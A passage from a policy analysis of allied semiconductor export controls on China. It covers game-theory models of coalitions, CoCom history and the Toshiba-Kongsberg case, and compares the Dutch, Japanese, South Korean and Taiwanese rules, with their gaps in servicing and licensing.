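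In its study of allied controls, CSIS argues that partial controls have nearly all the drawbacks of strict ones and few of the benefits. Companies move production abroad and China invests in substitutes, but Chinese fabs still get many of the tools. This seems right for etching and deposition, where several countries make competing machines, but too pessimistic for lithography, because China still has no EUV machines despite the many gaps in controls on other tools.

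### The coalition problem as a game

Game theory can show why suppliers may fail to cooperate even when both would gain from it. Take two countries, A and B, whose companies make interchangeable tools. If both countries sell to China, each earns $5 billion a year. If only one sells, it earns $9 billion, slightly less than the whole market because it cannot fill every order. If both restrict sales, each earns nothing but gets a security benefit it values at $7 billion. A country that restricts alone gets no security benefit, because the other country supplies the tools instead.

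| Billions of dollars a year (A, B) | B restricts | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 7, 7 | 0, 9 |
| **A sells** | 9, 0 | 5, 5 |

A does better by selling whether B restricts (9 instead of 7) or sells (5 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both sell and get 5, although each would get 7 if both restricted.

A greater shared threat changes this. If both countries value the security benefit at $12 billion, each wants to restrict if the other does, but neither wants to go first unless it trusts the other to follow.

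Cooperation is harder when the countries disagree about the threat. Suppose joint restriction is worth $12 billion to A and $3 billion to B. B would sell regardless of what A did, and would prefer both countries selling, which is worth $5 billion to it, to both restricting. This probably resembles the disagreement between Washington and its allies better than the symmetrical game does.

A could pay B not to sell. B would need at least $6 billion a year to make restricting worth as much as the $9 billion it could earn by selling alone. A would be willing to pay up to $7 billion, the difference between its benefit when both restrict ($12 billion) and its earnings when both sell ($5 billion). A deal is therefore possible, but with a margin of only $1 billion a year.

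A could instead punish B. A penalty of more than $6 billion would also stop B from selling, but it would leave B with $3 billion instead of the $5 billion it had before. B would then have good reason to remove whatever exposed it to the penalty, such as American parts in its machines.

Repetition can also sustain cooperation. Go back to the original payoffs, and assume that once either country discovers the other cheating, both sell from then on. A loyal country gets 7 every year. A cheat gets 9 a year until the other country finds out, then 5. Let *d* be what a dollar next year is worth to a government today, and *n* the number of years before discovery. Staying loyal pays if

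7 ≥ 9(1 − dⁿ) + 5dⁿ

which simplifies to dⁿ ≥ 0.5. If discovery takes one year, cooperation holds as long as the government values next year's dollar at 50 cents or more. If it takes three years, the figure rises to 79 cents, and if it takes six, to 89 cents. Good enforcement therefore helps to hold a coalition together as well as catching individual sellers.

The tool shortage of 2026 makes cooperation easier. If other customers replace two-thirds of lost Chinese sales, the gain from being the only country to sell to China falls from $9 billion to $3 billion. Even the country least concerned about the threat would then be no better off leaving the coalition, though the temptation to leave would return if demand for tools slumped.

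The model leaves out Chinese retaliation, which would make restricting more costly for an ally, and the possibility that a government cares more about one large company's profits than about the national total. It also treats the tools as interchangeable, although lithography machines and etching machines do different jobs.

### What political scientists have found

Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) studied about a hundred cases of economic sanctions since the Second World War. She found that other countries were more likely to join when the leading country bore significant costs itself and when an international institution called on its members to act. She argues that visible costs make the leader's commitment believable, so other countries worry less that it will abandon them later.

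American officials seem to have reasoned similarly in 2022. According to CSIS, the United States restricted its own companies first partly to show allies that it would bear the same kind of costs it was asking them to bear. It also wanted to act quickly because Chinese firms were already stockpiling. By the same logic, Washington probably weakened its case when it eased the rules on H200 sales to China in 2026. Dutch and Japanese officials can reasonably ask why their companies should give up sales while Nvidia gets more.

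Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) is a history of CoCom, the Western committee that controlled exports to the Soviet bloc. He found that allies cooperated best when the United States limited the list of controlled goods to those of clear military importance and followed the rules strictly itself. Discipline weakened in the 1970s, when the United States requested more exceptions than any other member. It also weakened when Washington tried to damage the Soviet economy more generally, as in the 1982 dispute over a gas pipeline.

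An ally may agree to withhold tools for making military chips but see a ban on tools for ordinary factories as an attempt to hold back China's economy. This is a problem for the current restrictions, because they are partly meant to preserve a broad lead in AI.

Daniel Drezner's "Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions" (2000) examined why sanctions with many participants often do worse than sanctions by one country. He concluded that the main problem is keeping a coalition together after it has agreed. Members of informal coalitions gradually relax their restrictions, but an international organisation can help hold them to their promises. If this applies to chips, getting the Netherlands and Japan to announce controls was not enough, because both may gradually relax them.

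These findings apply imperfectly to the tool restrictions. Most of Martin's and Drezner's cases are sanctions meant to make a government change its behaviour, after which trade can resume. The tool restrictions are meant to deny China a capability for as long as possible, so allies cannot expect their losses to end soon.

In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global economic networks often run through a few hubs. They say a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to gather information about everyone on the network or to cut an adversary off. Their main examples are the internet and the SWIFT system for messages between banks.

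Agreement among suppliers of chipmaking tools matters less if one government can control the hub by law. The most important hub is ASML, which is under Dutch jurisdiction. Washington bases its claim over ASML's machines on their American parts and technology, including light sources from Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in San Diego. But the United States did not press this claim in October 2022. Its rules for foreign-made products covered advanced chips but not the machines that make them, as The New York Times explained in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S.*, so the White House had to persuade its allies.

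When the United States exploits its central position in the chip supply chain, it also encourages others to build supply chains that avoid it. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers were requiring toolmakers to remove American citizens from their supply chains and ship from outside the United States. CSIS also quotes a Japanese executive who said his company would develop one supply chain for the American-led bloc and another for the Chinese-led one. If many companies did this, Washington would gradually lose the power that makes its threats against allied firms believable.

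### How CoCom worked

The United States and its European allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949, and Japan joined soon afterwards. The members met in secret and had to agree unanimously on which products to withhold from the Soviet bloc. A member that wanted to sell a listed product had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could block the sale.

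At first CoCom had most of what a coalition seems to need, judging by the game. Its members feared the same adversary. Bown points out that Europe also depended on American aid, so the list largely reflected American wishes. A 1951 law let Washington cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc.

Members still disagreed about China. From 1952 they restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. Britain saw less danger in trade with China and wanted more of it, so in 1957 it dropped the extra restrictions. Most other members soon did the same, while the United States kept a nearly complete embargo until 1971.

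By the 1980s, European and Japanese companies made their own advanced technology and had more sales to lose, so their governments wanted a shorter list of restricted products. According to Bown, they also suspected the US government of defining those products to cover European and Japanese exports but not those of American competitors.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

In 1981 a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections arranged to buy four milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) puts the price at $17.4 million. Each two-storey machine could shape a propeller 30 feet across while moving along nine axes at once. Smoother propellers make submarines quieter and harder to track. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied computer controls and signed a five-year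 service agreement. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviets four more machines for $10.7 million.

CoCom banned the sale of milling machines with more than two axes to the Soviet bloc, as the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* explains. Toshiba Machine therefore told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler, permitted model. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that the controls it supplied were for less capable machines. Both governments approved the exports. They had the same list of banned goods, but neither checked the exports well enough to enforce it.

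The Christian Science Monitor noted that no CoCom member could legally supply the machines, so Toshiba Machine, like the lone seller in the game, had no law-abiding competitors for the contract. It kept the sale secret for about six years. Accounts differ on how the sale came to light. An employee of a Japanese trading company may have reported it to CoCom, or the Pentagon may have noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter.

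Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year. The ban cost the company an estimated $100 million or more, according to King's College London. A Japanese court later imposed a fine of only $15,000. In Norway, police had charged one of eight suspects when a two-year time limit on prosecutions expired.

Toshiba and Kongsberg were not the only offenders. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. These other sales make it hard to say how much harm Toshiba's machines did. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, and Toshiba claimed that the Soviets already had French equipment.

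The scandal did improve enforcement. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five, and its trade ministry increased its licensing officers from ten to fifteen. Norway announced a law that would extend the time limit to ten years and cover services as well as goods. These details come from the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987), in which the Reagan administration urged Congress not to make sanctions against allied companies compulsory. It argued that compulsory sanctions would invite retaliation and make allies less willing to cooperate.

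In 1988, Congress passed a compromise law that punished both companies and let the United States ban imports from future violators or sue them for damages. But the law also began to remove many restrictions that only the United States applied. Congress softened the penalties partly because the American military needed some of the companies' products, including Kongsberg's missiles. Washington would have a similar problem with ASML today, since American chipmakers depend on its machines.

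Bown sees another drawback, which is that harsher penalties for breaking an agreed rule make allies less willing to agree to it. Nobody learned how serious this effect would have been, because the Soviet bloc collapsed soon afterwards. CoCom's procedures still worked, but its members no longer had a common adversary, and they disbanded it in 1994.

### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement is too slow

CoCom's main successor is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which was founded in 1996 and now has 42 member countries. It aims to keep weapons and dual-use goods from terrorists and dangerous regimes, without naming a particular adversary. Changes to its control list need unanimous consent, so Russia, which is a member, can block any new restriction, including one meant to slow China. Taiwan is not a member. Members also make their own licensing decisions, so none can veto another's sale as CoCom's members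 could.

Even without a Russian veto, the process would be slow. Members normally agree on changes once a year, in December, and each country then has to write them into its own law. A proposal made in January could take well over a year to bind exporters, and Chinese fabs could stockpile tools in the meantime.

The existing list also just misses the machines at the centre of the dispute. It covers lithography machines whose light has a wavelength below 193 nanometres, which includes EUV. Machines with longer wavelengths count only if they can print features of 45 nanometres or less, by this formula:

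feature size = wavelength × 0.35 ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. An advanced immersion machine uses 193-nanometre light and has an aperture of 1.35, so its calculated resolution is 50 nanometres and the list does not cover it. But a fab can use the machine to make 7-nanometre chips with multi-patterning. The Netherlands and Japan therefore had to adopt their own rules to restrict immersion machines.

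### Small-group arrangements

Smaller coalitions can act faster, especially when their members agree about the threat. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and 37 other governments restricted high-tech exports to Russia. For chipmaking tools, the United States at first needed only the Netherlands and Japan, and the three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. They did not publish a text or create an organisation to check that each complied. By Drezner's reasoning, the understanding is therefore likely to erode.

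In September 2024 BIS tried a more formal approach for quantum computers, certain chipmaking tools and some other technologies. It required licences to export these items to almost every country, but exempted countries that had adopted equivalent controls. BIS publishes a table of which countries qualify for which items. This approach lets a group of governments build up a common control list without needing Russia's agreement.

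The exemption is a small reward for joining, because it spares an ally paperwork on imports from the United States but does not replace lost sales in China. It also applies item by item, so a country can qualify by listing a machine even if it differs from the United States on servicing, named buyers or enforcement.

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, is the broadest of the new groups. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts seven original signatories, including Japan and South Korea, and 25 by August 2026. The Netherlands joined in June, while it still disagreed with Washington over the MATCH Act (Martindale, 2026, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*).

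A country's membership in Pax Silica is weak evidence of its policy on chipmaking tools. The *Pax Silica Declaration* does not mention export controls. It refers to cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies, which lets each member keep its existing policy. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as non-binding and finds no new semiconductor policy in it. According to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether the initiative would reduce exports to China.

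Pax Silica could still give allies a reason to cooperate, because it promises trusted partners access to advanced AI technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that Washington had not yet attached any licensing requirements to this promise. Unless Washington makes access depend on a country's export rules, a member can sell tools to China without losing that access.

On 15 November 2026 ten Pax Silica members, including Japan and South Korea, signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. They plan five working groups, including one on technology security, and a joint list of critical technologies that need more protection. The Netherlands and Taiwan were not among the ten. The Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration*, citing the Financial Times, says Helberg expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the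 European Commission to sign the following week.

According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the new declaration does not ban any trade or create treaty obligations. A joint list could eventually help countries restrict the same items, but they would still have to agree on issues such as buyers, servicing and licensing.

Pax Silica doesn't offer much compensation either. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this the government had committed or spent. Even the full amount would be less than 3% of what ASML alone expects to sell in China in 2026.

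## Where the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan stand

Members of Pax Silica keep their own export rules, so the best evidence of an ally's position is its national law and the licences it grants. The Netherlands and Japan matter mainly because they sell chipmaking tools. South Korea and Taiwan sell few of the critical tools, but they make most of the world's advanced chips and memory, and their companies own factories in China that need American equipment.

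American law also treats the two pairs differently. The December 2024 rule exempts Dutch and Japanese tools but not South Korean or Taiwanese ones. A South Korean company needs a US licence to sell an advanced Chinese fab an etching machine with even one American-made chip, regardless of South Korea's own rules. The United States relies on the Dutch and Japanese governments to block the same sale by their companies.

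### The Dutch rules

ASML's lithography machines are the most important Dutch chipmaking tools. Among other Dutch companies, ASM makes deposition tools and Besi makes bonding machines that join chips into stacks.

An EU regulation sets a common list of dual-use goods that need a licence to leave the Union, but national authorities decide each application. A member state can also put goods on its own list for public security reasons, and other members may then apply that list. In a March 2023 letter announcing the first national controls on chipmaking tools, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, questioned whether other members would copy them quickly, because few had such equipment. The letter is in *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), a record of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house.

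EUV machines were already on the common list, so the Dutch government could stop the 2019 sale to SMIC by withholding the licence, without making a new rule.

Immersion DUV machines were not on the list, so restricting them required new legislation. The IET, a British engineering institution, said Schreinemacher's letter gave the first public details of what the Netherlands and Japan had agreed with the United States that January. The Dutch government (2025) has since amended its rule twice to cover more tools, and a third change moved part of the list to the EU.

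| In force | Main change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Licences for newer immersion machines (ASML's NXT:2000i and later) and some deposition tools |
| September 2024 | Licences for two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and 1980i |
| April 2025 | Licences for some measurement and inspection tools and other equipment |
| November 2025 | Several items move from the Dutch list to the EU list |

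The Wassenaar formula narrowly misses immersion machines. The Dutch rule keeps its 45-nanometre limit but changes the constant from 0.35 to 0.25, as the official gazette shows in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025). For an advanced immersion machine, the result is

193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 = 35.7 nanometres

With this constant, a machine that uses 193-nanometre light meets the limit if its numerical aperture is about 1.07 or more. The numerical aperture can exceed 1 only if the light passes through a liquid, so the formula separates immersion machines from dry ones.

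The rule then sorts immersion machines by overlay, or alignment accuracy. The stricter group, with errors of 1.5 nanometres or less, matches the NXT:2000i and its successors. The 2024 amendment added machines with errors of up to 2.4 nanometres. Less accurate immersion machines need no licence. The rule also covers equipment designed to raise the output of a restricted machine by as little as 1%, which could affect the upgrades Chinese fabs have been making.

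The 2024 amendment tightened controls less than it seemed to, because the United States already required licences for the two older models when they were going to certain advanced Chinese fabs. Once the Dutch government introduced its own requirement, ASML had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington, according to the company's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). The Dutch requirement covers more buyers, because it applies to every destination outside the EU. It also gave the Dutch government the decision on the most sensitive sales.

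In April 2023 a Dutch member of parliament asked whether Germany and other countries were restricting chip technology to the same degree. The Dutch government replied that its measure covered only Dutch technologies but that it wanted to make such decisions part of European policy, according to a record of the Tweede Kamer. This partly happened in November 2025, when the European Commission's new common list included the newer immersion machines and some deposition tools. The older immersion machines and the inspection tools stayed on the national list, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). The Netherlands can no longer drop the licence requirement for the newer machines on its own, but it can still approve their export.

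### How The Hague uses its powers

In May 2026, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country's export rules are neutral between countries, that officials judge each application on its merits, and that an export control is not an export ban (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel*). He said the government broadly shared its partners' security concerns but took a "surgical" approach based on national security risks. The United States, by contrast, names China in its rules and presumes denial for many of the same tools.

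Case-by-case licensing can still be strict. The original Dutch rule lets the government withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign or security policy. At the end of 2023, the government partly revoked ASML's licence to ship the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). Bloomberg reported that Washington had asked ASML to cancel some of those shipments.

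The Dutch government appears to approve many sales of the two older models, since China still accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. Nobody outside the government can calculate the approval rate. In January 2025 the government said it would leave most of ASML's exports out of its published figures on dual-use goods, citing commercial confidentiality.

The Netherlands has no equivalent of the US Entity List. Officials can reject an application to export a machine to SMIC, but a SMIC fab can buy an unlisted Dutch tool unless another rule applies. The Dutch national list also omits the hybrid bonding machines that Besi makes. These machines are increasingly important for AI because chip designers now get much of their extra performance by stacking chips.

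Servicing is the largest difference from American policy. In September 2024, after reports that some of ASML's servicing licences would lapse, the Dutch foreign ministry said that ASML needed a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for restricted machines it had already sold, but indicated that it was not planning further limits, according to the Taipei Times (2024). ASML was still servicing machines in advanced Chinese fabs in June 2026, according to ChinaTalk. The Dutch government could stop much of this work without a new law by refusing licences for parts.

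Washington has also questioned Dutch enforcement. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that an EUV machine might be operating in China, which ASML denied (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). Asked about the claim in July, the minister said the authorities had no grounds for enforcement action at that time. The minister also agreed that neither unproven allegations nor foreign pressure should steer Dutch export controls (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*).

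The claim seems unlikely to be true of a complete, working EUV machine. ASML installs and maintains these machines and has sold them to only a handful of companies, so it should notice if one goes missing. Parts would be much easier to smuggle.

Dutch ministers accept restrictions based on a specific military risk, but they have consistently rejected an American claim to set them. The foreign ministry called that claim "unacceptable between partners" in November 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The Dutch government would have less reason to support a China policy that it sees as protecting an American lead in AI than one aimed at weapons.

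### Japan's controls

Japan sells a wider range of tools than the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron makes about 90% of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and later develop the pattern, and nearly all of those used with EUV machines. Screen is a leading maker of cleaning tools. Lasertec makes the inspection machines that use EUV light to check the masks carrying a chip's pattern. Nikon is the only company besides ASML with an established immersion lithography business. Japanese firms also supply most of the world's advanced photoresist.

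The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets Japan's trade ministry, METI, require a licence for listed goods and technology. METI added 23 types of chipmaking tool to its list on 23 July 2023:

| Step in chipmaking | Types of tool added |
|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 |
| Lithography and related equipment | 4 |
| Etching | 3 |
| Cleaning | 3 |
| Annealing (heat treatment) | 1 |
| Inspection | 1 |

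Japan's first list covered more chipmaking steps than the Dutch one because Japanese companies make tools for more of those steps. The list may have cost them less than its length suggests, because each entry applies only to tools with particular technical features. A fab making older chips can often buy a similar machine that falls just outside the definition.

The rule does not name China, and the trade minister at the time, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan did not have any particular country in mind. But exporters need an individual licence for each sale to China, while they can use a simplified licence for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. METI can therefore tighten or loosen restrictions on China without changing the published rule.

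Japan has extended its export controls several times. In September 2024 it added scanning electron microscopes for analysing chips, low-temperature circuits, quantum computers and technology for gate-all-around transistors, a newer design. It proposed further controls on chip-related technology in January 2025, and these took effect that May. Since October 2025 exporters have also had to check more carefully whether certain goods not on the control list could contribute to conventional weapons.

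Japan publishes a list of foreign organisations, the End User List, and added about 40 Chinese ones in January 2025. It has a narrower purpose than the US Entity List. Exporters must apply for a licence to supply a listed organisation unless the goods clearly will not be used for weapons of mass destruction. Exports to a fab that makes phone processors could pass this test even if the United States has blacklisted the fab.

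Two other gaps probably matter more. Tokyo Electron can still service etching and deposition tools in Chinese fabs known to make advanced chips, according to ChinaTalk, while its American competitors cannot. Japanese suppliers can also sell many components to Chinese toolmakers, including substitutes for American pumps and valves that the toolmakers can no longer buy. Over time, these components could help China replace the machines that Japan restricts.

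Tokyo Electron, which made about half its sales in China at the 2024 peak, would lose the most from stricter rules. Japan's government also has to consider carmakers and other companies that depend on Chinese minerals. In September 2026 it protested against new Chinese measures that will limit Japan's exports of a chemical used in chipmaking, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026).

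In some ways, Japan is closer to Washington in 2026 than the Netherlands is. It signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, and its relations with China are much worse. But it has not matched the American restrictions on servicing, and it does not seem to have issued a major new rule on chipmaking tools since 2025. Despite its quarrel with Beijing over Taiwan, Japan has not given up its companies' business in China.

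ChinaTalk argues that Japan and the Netherlands have tacitly accepted Washington's use of its rules on foreign-made goods to block sales of restricted tools through other countries, such as a Japanese machine shipped from a plant in Southeast Asia. This covers some diversion and is politically easy for both governments, because neither has to tighten its own law. It does not cover machines that either government has licensed for direct sale to China.

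### South Korea's own controls

South Korea's most important restricted product is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The country also has a growing tool industry. Semes, a Samsung subsidiary, makes cleaning and other equipment, while Wonik IPS and Jusung Engineering make deposition tools. Hanmi Semiconductor is a leading maker of thermal compression bonders, which use heat and pressure to join the layers of an HBM stack.

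South Korea's Foreign Trade Act lets the government require licences for "strategic items". The list of these items mostly follows Wassenaar and the other international agreements. South Korea does not appear to have adopted an equivalent of the 2023 Dutch and Japanese rules. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that the United States had asked South Korea to adopt similar restrictions on tools and technology for advanced processors and memory.

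This gap makes little difference for lithography, since South Korea makes no immersion machines, but it matters more for bonders. CXMT needs them to turn its memory chips into HBM, which is scarce in China. The US House bill text published on 8 December 2026 covers thermal compression and hybrid bonding machines, according to 권 (2026), in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민[종합]*. A Korean bonder with American parts may already need a US licence to be sold to some Chinese customers, but there is no sign that the South Korean government would itself stop the sale.

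The American restriction of December 2024 on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) applies to Samsung and SK Hynix because they use American technology to make it. The exemption for allied toolmakers does not cover memory. South Korea did not need to pass a matching rule for the two companies to stop selling HBM to China.

South Korea controls technology exports more strictly than goods exports. Companies must notify the government, or in some cases get its approval, before exporting "national core technologies", which include advanced memory processes. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten people, including former Samsung employees, over the alleged leak to CXMT of advanced technology for DRAM, the working memory from which HBM is made. The government has a commercial reason to enforce this law because it protects South Korea's lead in memory. A ban on selling bonders would reduce Korean toolmakers'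 income, although it would also protect Samsung and SK Hynix from a competitor.

### Korean and Taiwanese factories in China

South Korea's largest exposure is as a buyer of tools. Samsung makes NAND flash memory, which stores data without power, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. Estimates from the past few years put Xi'an at around 40% of Samsung's NAND output and Wuxi at a similar share of SK Hynix's DRAM. The American rules of October 2022 would have cut these plants off from much of the equipment they use, so Washington made an exception, which it has since narrowed:

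| Period | American permission |
|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | One-year exemption |
| October 2023 to December 2025 | Open-ended "validated end-user" status |
| 2026 | Permission for one year |
| 2027 | Not yet issued on 9 December 2026 |

A validated end-user is a foreign plant that BIS has approved in advance, so suppliers can ship it an agreed range of tools without applying for a licence each time. When BIS announced the withdrawal of this status in August 2025, it estimated that this would add about 1,000 licence applications a year. It said it intended to let the companies run their existing plants but not expand them or upgrade their technology. The annual permissions for 2026 avoided most of the paperwork.

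The one-year permissions did not remove the uncertainty, because chipmakers plan production lines several years ahead. For example, SK Hynix might need 100 tools to convert a line and plan to install half in 2026 and half in 2027. If the US government refused permission for the second half, the company could be left with a line that can't make either the old product or the new one efficiently. It would be safer to buy all the tools early or not start the conversion.

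Samsung and SK Hynix are raising spending on equipment through 2027 to upgrade existing lines at their Chinese NAND plants, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026). They seem to have chosen to invest while they can. This is hard to reconcile with the policy BIS announced in 2025. The US government may be allowing more than it said it would, or the companies may be using tools they already have and tools from other countries.

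AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports that US officials have held up licences for tools SK Hynix wants to expand production at Dalian. The company had argued that more production there would help pay for new memory plants in New York. According to 권's account of a Reuters report, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, dropped the $45 billion New York plan in early December because of the delay. Solidigm said only that it was considering various options and had no definite plan.

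The case shows how two American aims can conflict. Washington wants Korean companies to build in the United States, but profits from their Chinese plants help fund this. SK Hynix had an obvious interest in presenting the matter this way. Memory makers were earning very high profits in 2026, so it is not clear that the company needed money from Dalian to finance New York.

Restricting these plants does less to slow Chinese AI than restricting SMIC or CXMT, because the plants' owners can decide not to sell HBM or advanced processors to China. The plants still carry some risk, since Chinese employees learn to run advanced equipment there and Beijing could conceivably take over a plant in a crisis. But if the plants fell behind, the Chinese memory makers YMTC and CXMT would probably gain some of their customers.

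The House bill would exempt existing plants owned by companies headquartered outside China. Korean companies would therefore avoid direct harm, according to *美, 對中 반도체 규제 강화...삼성·SK 中공장은 예외* (홍, 2026). They would still need the annual permissions. The South Korean government has asked Washington to keep the plants running smoothly, arguing that the world's memory chip supply depends on them. Roughly a third of the country's chip exports went to China in 2024, so the government has a strong reason to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing.

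TSMC's plant in Nanjing, which makes chips at 28 and 16 nanometres, also lost its validated status at the end of 2025 and received a one-year permission for 2026. The plant accounts for only a few percent of TSMC's capacity, so losing it would hurt the company far less than losing Xi'an would hurt Samsung.

### Taiwan

Taiwan matters because of TSMC, which makes around 90% of the world's most advanced processors. Taiwanese companies also make many parts for foreign toolmakers, but few complete machines for the critical steps in chipmaking.

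Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit for "strategic high-tech commodities". The government takes most of its list of these goods from the EU's, and adds a dozen kinds of chipmaking equipment that need permission to go to mainland China. Unlike the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, Taiwan names China in its rules. It also blacklists organisations, and in June 2025 it added 601 from China, Russia, Iran and elsewhere, including Huawei and SMIC.

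Formally, this makes Taiwan's policy the closest of the four to that of the United States. The legal publisher JD Supra notes that Taiwan had pledged to support the American rules before the Dutch and Japanese announced theirs in 2023. The listing of Huawei may have changed little in practice, because American rules had barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips since 2020.

A blacklist naming Huawei also would not have prevented it from obtaining dies from TSMC after that ban, because third-party design firms placed the orders. TSMC halted shipments in late 2024, after TechInsights found a TSMC die in a Huawei chip.

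BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires foundries to treat any chip made on a process at 16/14 nanometres or below as a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. One way to show this is to have an approved packaging company confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The packaging company can rely on information from the finished product, whereas the foundry may know only what the designer has told it.

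The BIS rule of November 2026 sharply narrowed this fast track to stop Chinese buyers from using shell companies in other countries. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports concern that the rule will also hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms, which used the fast track to process orders from legitimate foreign designers. The most important chip controls on both Taiwan and South Korea are therefore American ones that apply directly to their companies.

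Taiwan limits the spread of its chip technology for its own reasons. Companies need approval to build chip plants in mainland China, and the government has allowed only older processes there. In late 2025 officials described a rule that plants in other countries must stay two generations behind the newest process in Taiwan. For example, if Taiwan's three latest processes were 1.4, 1.6 and 2 nanometres, a foreign plant could use the 2-nanometre process.

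Taiwan's National Security Act also makes it a crime to pass certain "core key technologies" abroad, including processes at 14 nanometres and below. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three people with stealing secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process. One had gone to work for Tokyo Electron, and in December prosecutors charged that company's Taiwanese subsidiary with failing to prevent the theft. Taiwan evidently enforces these laws against companies from friendly countries too.

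TSMC has less to lose in China than ASML or Samsung. Chinese customers provide roughly a tenth of its revenue, and North American customers about three-quarters. Taiwan's government also has a strong reason to cooperate with the United States on export controls. It relies on the United States for weapons and hopes for American help if China attacks, but no formal alliance guarantees that help.

Taiwan's sharper disagreement with Washington is over where TSMC builds its factories. In January 2026 the two sides announced a trade deal that set a 15% tariff on most Taiwanese goods and included a promise that Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had talked of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain there, which Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called impossible. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on their factories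 gives other countries a reason to defend Taiwan, so a government there risks much less public support by restricting sales to China than by letting the newest processes leave the island.

### The gaps that matter most for advanced chips

The table compares each country's own policy with the American one. For South Korea and Taiwan, American rules fill some of the gaps.

| | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
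|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Items** | Most immersion machines; some deposition, cleaning and inspection tools; no national entry for hybrid bonders | 23 types of tool from 2023 and later additions | Mostly international lists; no known match for the 2023 Dutch and Japanese rules | EU-based list, plus a dozen kinds of tool for mainland China |
| **Buyers** | No blacklist; officials consider the buyer in each application | Blacklist concerned mainly with weapons of mass destruction | No known blacklisting of leading Chinese chipmakers | Huawei, SMIC and others listed |
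| **Servicing** | Licence needed for parts and software for restricted machines; work continues | Allowed in advanced fabs | No known special limit | Few critical tools of its own to service |
| **Enforcement** | Case-by-case licences; approval rate unknown | Individual licences for China; approval rate unknown | Active against technology theft; relies on American rules for HBM | Active against technology theft; missed Huawei's indirect orders |

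ASML's servicing of China's advanced fabs is probably the most important gap in the restrictions. It supports every immersion machine those fabs already have, and China has no good replacement for those machines. Whether a ban on servicing would do more damage than a ban on sales depends on how quickly machines fail without it. If Chinese fabs had 300 immersion machines and bought 50 a year, a ban on sales would leave them 50 machines short after a year. A ban on servicing would do equal damage if it put 50 of the existing machines, or a sixth, out of use in that time. Nobody knows whether the real share would be higher or lower.

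Continued sales of ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i machines to China are the next gap in the controls. A machine sold for making ordinary chips may end up making advanced ones through multi-patterning. The two gaps reinforce each other because each new machine brings more spare parts and trained engineers into China.

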